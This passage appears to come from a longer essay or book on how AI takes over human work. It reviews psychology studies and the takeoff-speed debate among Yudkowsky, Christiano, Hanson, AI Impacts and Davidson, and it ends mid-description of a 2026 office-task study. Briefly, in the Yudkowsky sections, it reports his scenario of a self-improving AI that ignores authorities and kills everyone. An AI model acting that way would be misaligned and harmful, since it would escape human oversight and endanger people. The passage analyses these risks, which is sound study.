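These cases all involve particular kinds of work. Psychologists have tested a more general idea, that advances in AI change what people think it means to be human. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began discussing it at Stanford when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they had noticed that people talking about such milestones sounded defensive and kept turning to what the machines couldn't yet do.

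Santoro and Monin started from social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with others. If AI is a rival group, people might change their criteria for being human. Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes, ten "shared" with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten "distinctive", such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. They checked the division with 200 people, who rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty, but only slightly more capable on the shared ones.

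For the main test, Santoro and Monin split about 800 people into two groups. One group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other read about what makes trees remarkable. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. The group that read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings than the group that read about trees. In a later experiment, simply telling participants that AI was improving had the same result. Santoro and Monin named this shift the "AI Effect", which is easy to confuse with the older AI effect, a term about what counts as intelligence in a machine.

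Santoro and Monin had predicted that people would downplay logic and language once machines had them, but the ratings of these shared attributes did not fall. Participants instead raised their opinion of morality and relationships. This fits poorly with the fifth stage, in which the worker disowns the job that the machine has taken.

Santoro and Monin's four experiments had nearly 5,000 participants in total, according to their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Samples of that size can detect even a slight shift in average ratings, so the evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence that it is important. Participants gave their ratings soon after reading an article, in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

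Later findings are mixed. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined agency, roughly the capacity to act and plan. Participants who perceived more agency in robots rated agency as less important to being human. In the second experiment, the drop was 0.42 points on the rating scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.60.

Threat is a weaker explanation. Xu and colleagues tested whether robots with more agency made people feel that the line between humans and machines was blurring, and whether that feeling lowered how important they rated agency. Robots with more agency raised this sense of threat by 1.01 points, and each point of threat lowered the importance rating by 0.08. Multiplying the two gives about 0.08, or a fifth of the total drop, so most of the effect must have come about in some other way.

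In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people about themselves before and after they saw responses written by language models. Afterwards, participants rated their own abilities to act and to feel more highly, but thought these abilities less unique to humans. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because an attribute can be essential to people without being unique to them, as having a heart is.

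Neither study repeated Santoro and Monin's design, so neither is a replication. All three studies also measured beliefs about human nature, not whether participants thought a machine should do their job. At most, they show that how people see themselves changes a little when they think about machines. It is still unclear whether people disown the abilities that machines acquire, as the fifth stage implies. Xu and colleagues found some sign of this, but Santoro and Monin found none.

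### Goods that gained value because people made them

Mechanization can also make human work more prized, as Kelly concedes when he discusses cloth. Automated looms make perfect cloth by the mile for a few cents, and he says the only reason to buy handmade cloth is to get the imperfections. Before the power loom, all cloth had imperfections, so nobody paid extra for them.

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that people came to value hand work because machines made cheaper alternatives. Hand-made goods cost more, so the small flaws that identify them show that the owner could afford them, and people come to see those flaws as beautiful.

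The law can protect such work as well as prohibit it. Machines can weave good tweed, but under the Harris Tweed Act 1993, only cloth that islanders have woven by hand at home in the Outer Hebrides may be called Harris Tweed.

Hand-woven cloth later became a luxury, which is an exception to the idea that people disown whatever machines can do, but its prestige saved few jobs. Britain had roughly 240,000 hand-loom cotton weavers around 1820 and perhaps 40,000 by 1850, and their wages had collapsed well before then. The luxury trade employed a small number of people, mostly in other places.

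Experiments suggest that creative work may follow the same pattern. According to *Defending humankind* (2023), people like the same artwork less when it is labeled as made by AI, because they find it less creative and feel less awe. The effect is stronger among people who believe that only humans can be creative. In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) reports a similar bias against stories and poems that readers believe a machine wrote, and describes it as very hard to overcome.

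These experiments show that people care who made something when a label identifies the maker. They don't show how much extra people would pay, or whether anyone would check who made a birthday card or the music in a lift. Surveys on which jobs people want humans to keep doing cover a related question about services.

### What redefinition does to the pace

Redefining human work as work for machines can hide the fact that machines have already taken it over. Weber asks where the laundresses, telephone operators, bus conductors and secretarial pools have gone. Hardly anybody misses them. In his view, machines took over most human tasks long ago, and people worry about the ones that are left.

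How much this redefinition of human work hides depends on how fast machines take over tasks. If machines take over three tasks a year and people need five years to stop thinking of each one as human work, about fifteen tasks will feel like recent losses at any time, whether machines have taken thirty in all or three hundred. If machines start to take thirty tasks a year and people adjust no faster, that number grows to 150. Redefinition can therefore hide a very large total that accumulates slowly, but it hides an acceleration much less well. To see the total, somebody would have to list what counts as human work today and leave the list unchanged.

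Once people look down on a job, machines can take it over faster, because fewer people train for it or defend it and employers who automate it meet less resistance. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands the same slogans for a public health campaign, and told some that a human professional had written them and others that an AI system had. People found less meaning in the task when they thought the slogans came from AI. If this also happens in real jobs, a worker who shares a task with a machine may care less about keeping the rest of it, though this is a guess based on a survey about slogans.

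This effect was limited in the historical cases. Contempt for a job sped up its handover to machines in the Gulf, where owners had a convenient substitute and governments enforced the ban. In Britain the handover took most of a century, and in India contempt has not yet been enough to bring it about.

How hard a handover is to reverse depends on why people stopped regarding the task as theirs. If a chip factory lost its machines, no number of willing people could take over. A parliament can repeal a ban, although by then few people may still have the skill or want the work back. Moral condemnation is probably most durable when the work was bad in itself. If Britain lost all its chimney brushes, householders would use central heating rather than send children up chimneys again. A ban on human driving would depend on machines being safer drivers than people, so the case for it would disappear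 if they turned out to be less safe.

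## The case for a sudden change

Nearly every machine that has taken over human work so far was built to do one thing. A cash machine can't sweep a chimney, for example. Somebody therefore has to develop a new machine for every task, so machines take over tasks one at a time. People who expect a sudden change can accept this history and still deny that it is any guide to a machine that could learn any job people gave it.

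Those who expect a sudden change argue that the machine behind it would take over many jobs at once, could run in millions of copies, and could improve its own design. They also argue that it might be only a small step beyond machines that can do none of this.

### One set of abilities, many jobs

An engineer who retrains as a lawyer has to learn statutes and cases, but she already knows how to read closely, plan, remember and explain. If most human jobs draw on abilities like these, a machine that acquired them would become able to do many jobs at about the same time.

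Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that the change will be sudden. In an online exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual change, he argues that natural selection shaped human brains for work such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). People with much the same brains later built nuclear power stations, although evolution had never selected anyone for metallurgy. Yudkowsky concludes that some core set of abilities works for a vast number of tasks beyond the few it evolved for, and that AI researchers could come across it too.

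He did not think the AI of 2021 had found it. The language model GPT-3 could handle a wide variety of text problems, but he thought it did this by memorizing shallow patterns from huge amounts of data, without generalizing much beyond them. He called this a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", less deep than a chimpanzee's. On this view, even if shallow systems take over many tasks one by one, that is poor evidence about what a deep system would do. The historical record therefore counts little against the argument, but the argument is also hard to test, because a defender can call every system shallow until one takes over all human tasks.

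Machines can take over many jobs at once only if the last ability they need is the same for all of those jobs. Suppose a thousand jobs all require reading, arithmetic and the ability to recover from one's own mistakes, and machines have only the first two. When machines learn to recover from mistakes, they can do all thousand jobs. But if each job also requires something of its own, such as steady hands or knowledge of one town's drains, machines will become able to do the jobs at different times.

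A related argument, discussed by AI Impacts, is that a machine good enough at everything a job requires may already be far better than people at some of it. A driverless car that is safe on every road might be vastly better than any driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that machines rarely have to replace people all at once. Drivers used computers to find their way long before computers could steer. But people can't use every machine ability separately like this. If a computer reacts quickly but steers badly, a human driver can't make use of its quick reactions.

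General systems could also arrive early, in a weak form. Christiano expects developers to build them as soon as generality is useful, even if the first ones are slow or expensive, so they would start below human level and improve. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but did not think the weak stage would last long, because once a weak general system caused excitement, its owners could give it a hundred times as much computing power. The two agree that general systems will probably begin weak, but disagree about how many years they will stay that way.

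### Copies instead of graduates

A surgeon needs more than ten years of training, and the next surgeon needs just as long. A trained AI system is a file, so a second copy needs only another computer to run on. Training also uses far more computing power than running one copy. If a laboratory trains a system on 100,000 chips, and each copy needs ten chips to run, the laboratory can start 10,000 copies on the day training ends. Hardware still limits the number of copies, since a million would need ten million chips, but adding them doesn't require waiting for a new generation of workers to grow up.

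AI Impacts thinks this argument rests on a confusion, because all software is easy to copy. A company can put a better audio player on millions of machines, but those machines already have a slightly worse one. Copying can therefore make an existing jump larger, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. The argument works only if the first capable system has no predecessor that is nearly as good.

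However, a system can be nearly as good as its successor and still be useless. No wholesaler would have wanted the invoice checker that missed one difference in five, even though it could have run in any number of copies. If a small improvement makes a system useful for the first time, copying lets everybody have it at once.

More copies may also bring less and less benefit. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a future he does not expect, where millions of artificial John von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. If output grew with the logarithm of the number of copies, a million would get only twice as much done as a thousand. People do combine their efforts badly. In 1999 Kasparov won a game of chess against "the World", a crowd who voted on each move. But Yudkowsky thinks machines would pool their abilities better than people do. Copies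 of one program would at least have no trouble understanding each other's notes.

### The remote employee

Copies of an AI change little outside the laboratory until somebody gives them work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that firms could start using them very quickly. Firms had to rearrange their work to get much out of the chatbots of the time. But an AI that could join calls, use the company's software and spend weeks on a project would fit into the arrangements firms already had for remote workers. He expected something like it by about 2027. Firms might still be learning to use the weaker systems when it arrived, so the economic gain could come suddenly.

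AI companies have since released agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could use a web browser by itself, but it prompted the user to take over when a website required a password or payment details.

Aschenbrenner's claim is about a machine that can do the whole job, so the limits of an early agent like this don't refute it. But even a machine that capable would need access to confidential files and somebody to answer for its mistakes, and firms handle both in ways that assume a remote employee is a person.

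Unlike Aschenbrenner, who expects an economic jump, Yudkowsky thinks regulation and habit will keep AI from having much effect on the economy, however good it becomes. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time, because most of the delay comes from approving and distributing the vaccine. In his main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year" until an AI powerful enough to ignore the authorities kills everyone. Slow adoption of a fully capable AI would therefore count against Aschenbrenner's version of a sudden change but not against Yudkowsky's, since he expects adoption to be slow.

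### Machines that design machines

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Vinge supported the idea by comparing human thought with natural selection, which can only test a design by trying it out in the world. People can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster, and he expected machines that think faster still to produce another speed-up of that kind. He also thought the event would probably surprise even the researchers, who might have been "just tweaking some parameters".

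Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

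Output took two minutes to double only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace of growth depends on both the size of each gain and how quickly it produces the next.

Yudkowsky uses *k* as a metaphor for what an AI gets back when it puts its intelligence into becoming more intelligent, and describes three outcomes:

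- **Fizzle** (*k* below 1): each gain makes only a smaller one possible, and progress peters out.
- **Combustion** (*k* slightly above 1): AI speeds up growth gradually, much as people have done by reinvesting their discoveries. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would eventually double every month to every year.
- **Explosion** (*k* well above 1, with quick reinvestment): one system improves itself until it far surpasses humanity.

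Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion. This would require an AI to make large gains by improving its own software or by renting more computers at short notice, since a new chip factory takes years to build. Each gain can be small if the gains come quickly. A system that improves by 0.1% every hour for a year ends up about 6,300 times better.

Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the difficulty more simply. Suppose Elon Musk could edit his own brain, and his first breakthrough took a year and made him slightly smarter. The next might take longer, because he has already found the easiest one, or less time, because he is now smarter. He makes ten breakthroughs in about four and a half years if each takes 80% as long as the one before, but in 33 years if each takes 25% longer. His self-improvement would look like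 an explosion only if each breakthrough took less time than the last.

Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence that later gains in intelligence won't become much harder. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argues that if a process as blind as natural selection kept making progress, researchers who become smarter as they go should do far better. This is some evidence that self-improvement would not stall, but evolution improved those brains from outside, and he admits that progress in engineering almost certainly follows a different curve from progress in evolution.

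AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. Christiano objects more specifically that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so the acceleration would begin early and build up. Yudkowsky answers that the mediocre stage might last a month, or even an hour, because crossing from a *k* of 0.999 to 1.001 makes an enormous difference.

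Alexander was not persuaded. He pointed out that in some laboratories interns do much of the work and a brilliant professor solves the problems they can't, so a worker can do two-thirds of research without being able to do all of it. When he wrote this in 2022, Codex, a program that writes computer code, was probably already making AI research a little easier. If that counts as mediocre self-improvement, the stage has lasted years. Yudkowsky could say that a tool used by researchers doesn't count, but then he needs some other sign that the stage has begun. How much AI now speeds up AI research is an empirical question.

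### Humans and other apes

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. In Alexander's summary, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and little changed. The number roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans, and the result was language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. If AI has a similar threshold, the last system below it might look like one more useful product.

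Alexander also converted the seven million years into AI time by matching 500 million years of animal evolution to the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, the step from chimpanzee-like to human takes about one year. He called the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", which seems right.

The best reply is that evolution was not selecting for engineering ability. Christiano points out that chimpanzees do not live by science or technology, so there was little selection for skill at either, even if a simple change would have improved it. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales soar as soon as it hires salespeople. AI companies look for whatever makes their products more useful, so they are less likely to miss such an easy gain for years.

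AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual cleverness than to language, which lets them build on what others have learned. This would weaken the analogy further, because language models may already have made that jump. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge that early humans had to accumulate.

Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had explained why AI might develop more smoothly than human intelligence, but had not shown that it would. He argued that the difference between apes and humans still proves that a small change to a brain can open up many abilities at once. He also asked for examples of the smooth pattern, pointing out that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that no monkey drives a car with only ten times as many accidents as a person.

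Other readers of the exchange have treated the comparison with apes as only modest evidence. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticizes Christiano's reply, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast change. Alexander thought Christiano had shown that the comparison shouldn't count for much. The comparison shows that such thresholds are possible, but one case is too few to tell how common they are.

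### How often technology has jumped

In their exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano each picked examples that suited his own view. Yudkowsky cited nuclear bombs and the Wright brothers, while Christiano cited computers and ships. AI Impacts instead tried to count jumps across many technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated until 2020).

The researchers collected suggestions, chose measures for which they could find historical data, and expressed each jump in years of earlier progress, as in the chess example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by two a year, and five years later it reached 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year jump. They called a jump of at least 100 years "large", and used their own judgement to decide whether it was "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

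They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Many came from patchy data, and only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14:

| Event | What improved | Size of jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
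| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | About 7,000 |
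| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. Trends averaged 0.001 such jumps a year, so any one trend had about a 5% chance of a jump over fifty years. The researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound. Even so, Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years' progress, but the image data covered only 2010 to 2012.

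Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, but not clearly cheaper for the same amount of destruction.

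AI Impacts offers an economic explanation for this. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would jump, but buyers would get little more for their money. This favours Christiano's view that progress is smoother in the things people pay for.

Other results better support the case for a sudden change. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at some point changed speed sharply, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She hadn't checked the pattern carefully, but if it holds, a jump is often the start of a faster period.

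The 1919 flight also shows how steady progress can cause a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until one could fly the 1,600 miles or so across. When Alcock and Brown did it, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest regular liner. Similarly, an AI could improve for years at most of a job, then take it over suddenly when it gained the one essential ability it had lacked. Grace thinks observers could have predicted the similar jump of 1957, because rockets were gaining speed faster than planes and would cross the ocean once they were fast enough. To predict a jump in AI, observers would first have to know which ability was missing.

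## The case for a gradual handover with a late acceleration

Some writers expect machines to take over tasks for decades with modest economic results, with most of the effect coming near the end. Similarly, the transatlantic speed record stayed the same for years while aeroplanes improved, then jumped when one could fly the whole way.

### An ocean rising over a landscape

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, the economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a cross-section of hilly country by the sea. Each point is a task, and its height is the advantage people have over machines. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground. Machines are better at the tasks under water, and people and machines are equally good at those along the shore. As machines get cheaper or smarter, the water rises and the shore moves inland.

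When machines take over a task, the people who did it lose work. But tasks mostly complement each other, so when machines do their part well, the human part becomes more valuable. In the 1920s, factories began to make cars largely by machine. Designers and machinists earned more because so much money now depended on their work, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. Hanson thought the gains had so far outweighed the losses.

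He then imagined the water reaching the edge of a wide plateau, which represents many tasks at which people have about the same small advantage over machines. One more small rise would flood them all. He expected economic growth to speed up then, for three reasons. Factories can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can raise a human one. The cost of computing, which would then set the cost of labour, falls faster than the economy grows. A faster-growing economy would also spend more on improving computers.

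The roboticist Hans Moravec had described the landscape ten years earlier, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). He put arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers had begun to flood the lowlands half a century before, and had driven out human calculators and record clerks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048. Hanson's article does not credit Moravec, but Hanson knew the essay, since he had cited it in an earlier paper for its forecast of computer power.

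In Moravec's version, nearly everybody lives on the peaks and only a few people work each patch of lower ground, so the same rise in the water displaces few people at first and many later. He was less successful in predicting the order in which machines would learn tasks, since they could hold a conversation before they could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

Hanson expected a plateau because he thought the first machines with human-level minds would probably be emulations, computer models copied from a scanned brain. An emulation would have roughly a person's strengths and weaknesses, so it would catch up with people at almost everything at about the same time. Developers have instead built general systems by training them on text, and such a system can be far better than people at one task and hopeless at another. There may still be a plateau, but Hanson's reason for expecting one no longer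 applies.

J. Storrs Hall replied to Hanson on the Foresight Institute's blog that the plateau is not really flat, because human ability is a range. He thought machines would need at least a decade, maybe two, to get from a housemaid's abilities to a rocket scientist's. He also noticed that computers were getting cheaper much faster than robot bodies, so for a while "beige boxes" might replace office workers while manual workers still cost less than a humanoid robot.

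Hanson's earlier paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, ranks all types of job by people's advantage over computers, from smallest to largest. Suppose this advantage is three times as large for a job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as for one a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three-quarters in only four years. Output per person more than doubles in that time, but the equations imply that wages fall by a quarter.

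No large economy has sustained growth of 22% a year, but the result doesn't depend much on that figure, since the same equations give six years with growth of 2%. It depends far more on the slope. If people's advantage differed by a factor of 1,000 between the two jobs, the flood would take about 22 years.

Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that another singularity was "perhaps just around the corner", but he sounded more cautious three years later. Econlib (2011) quotes him as saying that automation would "continue to slowly chip away" at human jobs, with no sudden threshold in sight. In the comments he added that he did expect "a speedup and a big sudden effect" within a century, but that it was not yet close.

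### Ten tasks of ten hours

Output can accelerate late even without a plateau. Suppose a joiner makes fitted kitchens, each requiring 100 hours of work split equally among ten tasks. If a machine takes over one task and does it instantly, each kitchen takes her 90 hours. If she still works 100 hours, she now makes 1.11 kitchens instead of one. If machines have taken over a share *f* of the work, output per worker is 1/(1 − *f*) times its starting level.

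| Tasks machines do | Human hours per kitchen | Output per worker | Gain from the latest handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | |
| 1 | 90 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 20% |
| 8 | 20 | 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | No human limit | |

The first five handovers together add one kitchen's worth of output, and the ninth alone adds five. If machines took over one task every ten years, the handover would look steady to somebody counting tasks, but output per worker would grow by about 1% a year in the first decade and 7% a year in the ninth.

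The example depends on several assumptions, and some of them do more work than others.

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take a person ten hours. If machines took no time and needed no help, automating nine of the tasks would raise output to ten times the original. If each automated task still takes a person one hour of setting up and checking, the job takes 19 human hours and output rises to only 5.3 times the original. Automating the tenth task raises output to ten times the original, and it can rise no further while each task still needs that hour. Computer engineers use the same calculation, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

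The *f* in the formula is a share of hours, so automating many short tasks may add very little to output. If installing the kitchen takes 55 hours and the other nine tasks take five each, automating those nine multiplies output by only 1.8.

The kitchen example assumes that each kitchen needs a fixed amount of every task. In practice, plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work, for instance when better drawings save time on cutting. Tom Davidson allowed for this in a 2023 model of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. When a share *f* of tasks is automated, output in his model is multiplied by at least 1/(1 − *f*), and his best guess for the maximum is the cube of that. With half the tasks automated, this gives between two and eight times the original output. Growth models and data are needed to estimate how strongly the remaining human tasks hold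 growth back. But if any task could fully replace any other, free machine work on a single task would already make output unlimited, so there would be no late acceleration.

A firm that automates some of its tasks can make more kitchens if the freed workers can do the remaining tasks and customers want the extra kitchens. Suppose instead that ten joiners each know how to do only one, different task. When machines take over five tasks, five joiners lose their jobs and the other five make as many kitchens as before. The firm's output per employee doubles, but the country gets no extra kitchens. Davidson's model also assumes that workers move to new tasks instantly, which he lists as a limitation.

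In this example, only human hours are scarce. In practice, building kitchens also takes timber, workshops and electricity, which would limit output once no human work remained. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI doing every cognitive task, with no additional buildings or equipment, would raise world output about sixfold.

The late acceleration depends on the list of tasks not growing. Suppose a joiner's machines do nine of her ten old tasks, and customers start to want two extra things that only people can do, at ten hours each. Each kitchen then takes her 30 hours instead of ten, so she makes 3.3 kitchens in the time she would have made ten. If people keep adding new work as fast as machines take over the old, as Kelly expected, the acceleration never happens.

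The most important assumption is probably that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first. If the first handover takes a year and each one after it takes twice as long as the one before, the ninth takes 256 years. Growth would then slow from 11% a year to less than 0.3% instead of accelerating late in the process.

Economists mostly agree that growth would speed up if machines took over the last task. Trammell and Korinek surveyed models of growth under advanced AI and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. Wages might rise or fall.

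### A slow takeoff that is still fast

In 2018 Paul Christiano expressed the gradual view as a forecast that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. It would likewise double over a complete eight-year period before it first doubled within two years. He called this a "slow takeoff".

A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, the fastest past doubling of world output took about 15 years and ended in 1977, and the one that ended in 2019 took 19. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore include a doubling nearly four times as fast as any before it, followed by even faster growth.

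Other writers have used the word differently. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "slow takeoff" for one that lasts decades or centuries, though he was measuring the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that Christiano's term means smooth. A smooth takeoff could finish earlier than a sudden one, because weaker systems would already be speeding up the work on stronger ones.

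Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff depends on how much each doubling time shrinks. Between 1100 and 1913, each doubling of world output took between a half and a third as long as the one before, so the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by his definition. The start of farming may not have been, since the *Takeoff speeds report* mentions that the doubling time plausibly shrank more than fourfold around then.

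Hanson saw much larger breaks because he compared whole eras. In IEEE Spectrum he estimated that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years or so under hunting, every 900 under farming and every 15 under industry. Based on these speed-ups of about 250 and 60 times, he suggested that a third might cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Both ranges rest on only two earlier transitions, one of them known only from very rough population estimates, which is weak evidence for a forecast.

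*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, shows how a smooth trend could only just pass Christiano's test. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, and AI produces a separate amount that triples annually. If AI starts at a little over 1 unit, total output in successive years is 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. Output almost doubles over the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. It doubles again in the fifth year. This counts as a slow takeoff, but growth rises from 7% in the second year to 100% in the fifth.

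If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the economy would fail the test, even though AI output would still grow smoothly. The first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, so the four years before it would look almost normal.

In this example, AI output is added to human output, whereas in the kitchen example machines make the remaining human work more productive. A commenter who is evidently Christiano argues that even modest help of this kind would slow the takeoff considerably, because early AI would already be raising growth. He had nevertheless raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of it on cases close to the boundary. Yudkowsky, who expects AI to have little effect on the economy until it is too late, rejects the test.

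### Davidson's three years

Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy measures AI's ability instead of output. Takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate 100%. The model weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that firms could reorganize for it within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they have done so.

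The model treats AI progress as growth in "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson's best guess was that a system able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them. He thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. Comparisons of brain size with intelligence suggested a gap of about 100 times, and the improvement between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested about 100,000 times.

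He then estimated how fast developers would cross the gap:

1. With rising human investment alone, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about threefold a year, and takeoff would last about eight years.
2. With AI also doing a growing share of the research and enlarging the economy that pays for it, his fuller simulation gave about five years.
3. When he ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs, the median was 2.9 years. One run in ten took less than 0.8 years, and one in ten took more than 12.5.

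Output in these simulations rises much as it does in the kitchen example. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time of world output is 21 years, so nothing looks unusual. It falls to 8.4 years with five years to go, 2.4 years with two to go, and about eight months with one to go. Davidson warned that the last doubling times are almost certainly too short, because in the model, firms use AI as soon as it can do the work.

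In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compared this kind of progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

Davidson's model assumes that each increase in effective compute brings a little more ability, so it cannot show that progress will be continuous. Its simulations can estimate how fast AI will improve, but they can never produce a sudden jump. Davidson separately gave a probability of about 6% to a jump near the human level equal to more than ten years of progress. After allowing for such jumps and for delays in using AI, he kept a median takeoff time of three years but widened the range, giving a 10% chance that takeoff would last more than 20 years.

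Davidson's dates are now mainly of historical interest. His median year for full automation was 2043, and 1% of his simulations reached it before the end of 2025. That didn't happen, but it barely tests the other 99%. When he assumed that human-level AI needed far less computing power to train, the median date moved up to 2033 and the median takeoff shrank to 1.7 years, so in his model an earlier arrival is also more sudden.

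A later review of Davidson's summary of the work, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff*, called the model "still (unfortunately)" the best available. Davidson acknowledged that one of its weaknesses was its "hacky assumptions" about when investors would recognize AI's potential and how much they would spend. In 2025 Epoch AI, the research group that had programmed the model, released a successor called GATE, in which investment depends on the returns investors expect. GATE mainly tracks economic output, so its results are not directly comparable with Davidson's three-year figure, which measures only what AI would be able to do.

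## Does machine ability rise evenly or in jumps?

Davidson assumed that ability rises smoothly with computing power. Researchers can test this by giving many AI systems the same kinds of task and recording how often each succeeds. Two groups have done this on a large scale, one with office work and the other with software, and found curves of very different shapes.

### A rising tide in office work

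Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, describe two ways machines could improve. In a "crashing wave", machines quickly go from nearly always failing at a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", machines get somewhat better at almost everything at once.

To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers at MIT FutureTech started from the US Department of Labor's list of 18,786 tasks that American workers do. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a language model might save at least a tenth of the worker's time, which left 11,768. GPT-5 turned these into short written scenarios containing all the information needed. Then 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

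People who had worked in the occupation for at least six months judged the answers without being told that machines had written them. Each person read five answers to the same scenario and scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to what a manager would think of it. A 7 meant the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better.

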